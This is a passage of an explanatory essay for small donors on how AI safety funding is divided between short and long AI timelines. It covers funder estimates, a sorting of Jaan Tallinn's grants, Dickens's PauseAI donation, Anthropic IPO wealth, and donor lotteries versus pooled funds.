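| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

Many of these figures are guesses. For Longview, which advises large donors, the bulletin doubled six months of growth in a running total on Longview's website. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the bulletin counts a quarter of that as AI safety funding. But the foundation's programme on "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

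Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. A donor who used 2025 grants to estimate how funding is split across the field would be relying on data from when the field was much smaller.

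By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving's share of the money will fall from about 74 percent in 2025 to about 56 percent in 2026. It will still be the main funder, but it will give only about three times as much as Longview, down from almost seven times in 2025, so it will find it harder to offset what the other funders do.

The smaller funding sources matter more to small donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund had expected to give $10 million to $20 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, took donations of any size. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, says it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million.

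Governments also fund some research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, leads an alignment research fund that has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In its first round, 60 of more than 800 applicants won grants. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, whose salaries are not included in these totals.

### Ten grants sorted by timeline

Delaney wrote in 2026 that it could be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. No such analysis seems to have appeared since.

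Anyone who tried to split the field's spending between the two timelines would have to choose a cut-off date, estimate when each grant will produce results, and decide how to count work that helps on both timelines. They would also have to spread grants over the years they cover, find out about unpublished ones, avoid counting money twice when it passes from one funder to another, and get figures for labour. A single decision could change the answer noticeably. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. If all of it counted towards 2026, it would be about 9 percent of the field's expected total, so moving the grant from one timeline to the other would shift the split by nine points.

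Tallinn's 2025 grants show how much the split between short and longer timelines depends on how one counts work that helps on both. The table below covers his ten largest grants for AI work, which total $12.2 million, and counts a timeline as short if AI arrives within five years. It first assigns each grant entirely to one timeline, then splits a grant evenly if the work plausibly helps on both. The sorting is illustrative, and the grantees might well disagree with it.

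| Grantee and main work | Grant | Assigned to one timeline | Share for short timelines if divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: forecasts and scenarios | $2,035,000 | Short | 100% |
| AI Policy Institute: opinion polls and policy proposals | $1,635,000 | Short | 50% |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): the case for an international ban on superintelligence | $1,607,000 | Short | 50% |
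| Lightcone Infrastructure: an online forum and a conference venue | $1,311,000 | Long | 50% |
| Palisade Research: demonstrations of AI's offensive abilities for policymakers | $1,133,000 | Short | 100% |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center: policy research | $1,022,000 | Short | 50% |
| PIBBSS: fellowships for researchers from other sciences | $1,014,000 | Long | 0% |
| FAR AI: technical safety research | $919,000 | Short | 50% |
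| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism: training and support for journalists | $783,000 | Long | 50% |
| Foundation for American Innovation: technology policy | $777,000 | Short | 50% |
| **Share of the money for short timelines** | | **75%** | **59%** |

Dividing the shared work between short and long timelines lowers the short-timeline share of funding by 16 points, from 75 to 59 percent. For a donor whose ideal split is 50:50, long timelines are underfunded either way, but if returns are logarithmic, a dollar for long timelines goes from being 2.9 times as valuable as a dollar for short timelines to 1.4 times. If her ideal share for short timelines is between 59 and 75 percent, dividing the shared work changes the advice from funding long timelines to funding short ones.

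Seven of the ten grants, with two thirds of the money, help on both timelines, and the grant list gives no reason to split them evenly. The short-timeline share of all the money would return to 75 percent if three quarters of each of these grants counted toward short timelines, and fall to 42 percent if only a quarter did. Tallinn's grants are a small part of the field's funding, so none of these percentages is an estimate for the field. About $5.3 million of the $12.2 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too.

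Dividing a grant between short and long timelines is a simplification, because some work can be fully useful on both. A law that makes AI companies test their systems, for example, could help whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. If shared work counts in full on both sides, short timelines get $11.2 million and long ones $9.1 million. For a donor with a 50:50 ideal, a dollar of specialised long-timeline work then does about 1.2 times as much good as a dollar of specialised short-timeline work. A dollar of work that was fully useful on both timelines would do as much good as those two dollars combined. Shared work is therefore the best choice if it is at least about 55 percent as effective on each timeline as work designed for that timeline. A donor who only asks which side is underfunded can easily overlook shared work.

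### Michael Dickens's choice in 2025

Most donors who published their reasoning in 2025 and 2026 looked for other kinds of gap. Michael Dickens, who writes regularly about where to donate, compared types of work in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He judged policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research and planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. He wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can show that it is safe. He doesn't expect this plan to succeed, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

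Dickens's case for PauseAI US is that it does things hardly anyone else is doing. He knew of only one other American group that organised protests, and he doubted its disruptive methods. Nobody else was running letter-writing campaigns. PauseAI US was also small and had no support from grantmakers. Dickens saw the lack of grants as a reason to give, though a donor who trusted the main funder might have seen it as a warning. He had looked for a grantmaker whose judgment he could follow and found none he trusted enough.

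Dickens also considered funding work to prevent aligned AI from harming animals, but decided against it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals. Work on that problem gets much less than 20 percent as much money as AI safety does, so if the marginal return is inversely proportional to spending, the next dollar should do more good there. This is the gap-filling argument with logarithmic returns. Dickens took it seriously but pointed out that the work he liked best within AI safety was also very neglected, perhaps more so. He added that a successful pause would leave more time to work on the problem of animals.

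Donors face the same difficulty with timelines. Long-timeline work may be underfunded overall even though a particular student programme already has all the money it can use. A group doing short-timeline work may also have no funders, even if that kind of work is well funded as a whole.

Dickens's choice is also hard to place on one side of the portfolio. A pause is most urgent if AI would otherwise come soon, but if it works, AI comes later. The formula for the ideal split takes the probability of each timeline as given, whereas supporters of a pause are trying to change those probabilities. To value their work, a donor needs to estimate how much better the future would be if AI came later. Forethought's comparison of 2027 with 2035 gives a rough idea. She also needs to add any reduction in takeover risk and estimate how likely her gift is to help bring about a pause.

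Other donors follow his reasoning. One reader wrote that his posts had inspired a large part of nearly $30,000 in donations, 70 percent of which went to AI policy organisations, mainly Palisade. Small donors who read the same few writers can end up filling the same gap.

### Gaps in who can give, and when

In 2026, some advisers urged donors to consider what they could do that larger funders could not. This comparative advantage matters because some recipients cannot accept money from every donor.

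An organisation that evaluates AI companies may have to refuse money from those companies, their foundations or staff who still own shares, to stay independent. Someone outside the industry can give without creating a conflict of interest. US law also caps what one person may give to a candidate for Congress at $7,000 across the primary and general elections, so a hundred small donors can give a campaign far more than one billionaire can give it directly. Donations to groups that are free of the lobbying limits on ordinary charities aren't tax-deductible, which matters less to a retired couple on a low tax rate than to a highly paid engineer.

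A table of spending by timeline would show none of these gaps. The field could reach its ideal split and still leave an evaluator short of money it can accept. Giving by comparative advantage can also conflict with gap-filling. Even if long timelines are underfunded, a donor may do more good by supporting a short-timeline evaluator if few other people can. In the 70:30 example, where a dollar for long timelines does 2.3 times as much good, her dollar to the evaluator would have to do more good than 2.3 ordinary short-timeline dollars. Some advocates think such opportunities can be ten times as cost-effective as what institutions or AI company staff can fund next year. That is plausible for a few political campaigns, but much less so for independent money in general, since several large funders also have no stake in an AI company.

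Political opportunities also expire. Advice from the summer of 2026 to support candidates in the midterm elections was useless after November. A donor who wants to support candidates in the 2028 elections has time to find out which ones need the money.

The case for giving quickly applies beyond politics. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. EA Funds expects far more money to enter the field soon and thinks there are too few organisations to use it. It says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. A small donor's advantage here is mainly the ability to make small grants. Coefficient Giving has plenty of money now and says it is limited mainly by staff time.

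### What new AI company wealth does to a gap

Much of the expected money comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The company has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) valued the fund, the pledges and the matches at about $144 billion on 23 November, $12 billion less than an estimate from four days earlier. The seven co-founders have also pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they can withdraw those pledges and have not decided who will receive the money.

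Little of this can reach charities right away. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, and groups working on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it.

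EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable giving across all causes. If 5 percent of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than all the funding it is expected to receive in 2026.

Money that arrives in 2028 is too late to help if AI transforms the world in 2027, but it could pay for years of work if that happens in 2040. A donor who finds that work that assumes long timelines is underfunded today should therefore ask whether later donors will fund it. If they will, the best projects of this kind to fund now are those that need to start early.

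The effect on a single grant can be large. Suppose a student programme does 2.3 times as much good per dollar as the best short-timeline project. If the donor does nothing, there is an even chance that a new funder will pay for it in full a year later. In that case her gift only brings the programme forward by a year, which might be worth a fifth of its full value. Her gift is then worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

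of what she would have expected without the new funder. The advantage over the short-timeline project falls from 2.3 to 1.4, and it disappears if the chance of a new funder rises above about 71 percent. The calculation ignores what the new funder does with the money she saves them, so it is too pessimistic if they would spend it on something else she values. It is too optimistic if waiting a year would have cost the programme less than she thinks.

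New money from AI companies will do less to fill gaps where funding must be independent of those companies. If most new donors own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, organisations that scrutinise those companies will be able to accept little of the new money. Groups that campaign for a pause may find it even harder to raise money, because a pause could reduce the value of their potential donors' shares. A small donor without such ties could therefore fill these gaps for longer than she could fill gaps that any donor's money would close.

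### A fund, a lottery or a single project

This is a lot to work out for a $20,000 gift, and the researcher Tristan Cook thought most small donors should not try. In *My recommendations for small donors*, written when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, he recommended that they enter a donor lottery, or give alongside a large funder they trust and accept that it may respond by spending its own money elsewhere. He suggested that people who work for an organisation they believe in could take a pay cut instead of donating.

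In a donor lottery, participants pay into a common pot, and a random draw chooses one of them to decide where all the money goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to what they paid. Someone who puts $20,000 into a $500,000 pot has a 4 percent chance of directing the whole pot, so on average she still directs $20,000. This is true whatever the other participants believe about timelines, because each of them also directs, on average, what they put in.

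The lottery makes better use of research time. If choosing well takes 100 hours, a donor who gives $20,000 on her own has to spend all 100. In the lottery she does the research only if she wins, so she spends four hours on average, and the research improves the use of 25 times as much money. It would then be worth her time to ask experts and properly study how the field's funding is split. The winner of a large pot might also gain access to opportunities closed to small donors. For example, *Lightcone Commons*, a platform where funders share recommendations from paid evaluators, is open only to people who give at least $100,000 a year.

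A lottery loses nothing to diminishing returns across the field, since $500,000 barely changes the total for either timeline. Returns might diminish if one small group received all the money, so the winner would probably have to divide it among several. Pooling also gives up some of the advantages of having many separate donors, because a single winner faces the same cap on gifts to a candidate as anyone else. The donor has a 96 percent chance of directing no money, which matters mainly to someone who wants to make a difference personally.

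Giving to a fund requires less effort, but fewer tested funds are available now. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), both funds the organization relied on in this area, the Long-Term Future Fund and one run by Longview, are closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible project evaluators about being assessed in 2026, but only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was ready. It plans to assess others early in 2027. A donor who wants to rely on an independent assessment of an AI safety fund may therefore have to wait while others are telling her to give quickly.

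EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000 to early-stage projects. EA Funds argues that a fund hears about more projects than an individual, knows the field better and spends less on administration for each grant. It also says that donors acting alone tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which is often what needs the money least. EA Funds has a stake in this argument because it is raising money for itself, but Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* also favours pooled funds in this area.

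The departing managers disagree with the new fund's use of a full-time team. The old fund relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, full-time grantmakers see too little of such work to develop deep views of their own, and so struggle to back promising ideas that others overlook. If that is right, the new fund may process applications faster but be worse at finding the most neglected projects. Its first public reports should make it easier to judge whether this is happening.

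A fund's grants also reflect its view of timelines. The Transformative AI Fund wants to create organisations that can use the money it expects in the coming years, and much of that work will be useful only if the organisations have time to grow. A donor who thinks work aimed at short timelines is underfunded might not want to support this approach, and EA Funds says that people who reject its reasoning may have good reason to give elsewhere.

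Judging a single project suits donors who know something that funds do not, or who can give where funds cannot. They can start from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommends grants beyond what Tallinn was funding. It lists gaps by organisation, so a donor can look for one that fits her ideal split of funding without estimating the gaps across the whole field. By late 2026 she would need to ask each organisation whether someone had already filled its gap.

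Cook also advised against thinking too long about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened without the gift. He guessed that this isn't worthwhile if everyone gives to whatever looks most cost-effective and the donor broadly shares the other donors' values, beliefs and approach to giving. Money her gift frees up will then go to something she also considers worthwhile. This answers the worry about the student programme if the donor trusts the people likely to fund it next year.

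Cook made an exception for donors who disagree with the large funder about values or facts, including AI timelines. A small donor's gift may achieve much less than it seems to if it frees the main funder to spend money on work that she expects to come too late, or too early, to be useful. She may then do better with her own research. Filling gaps based on timelines is mostly for donors in this position. A donor who has compared her forecast with the main funder's and found little difference can follow Cook's simpler advice.
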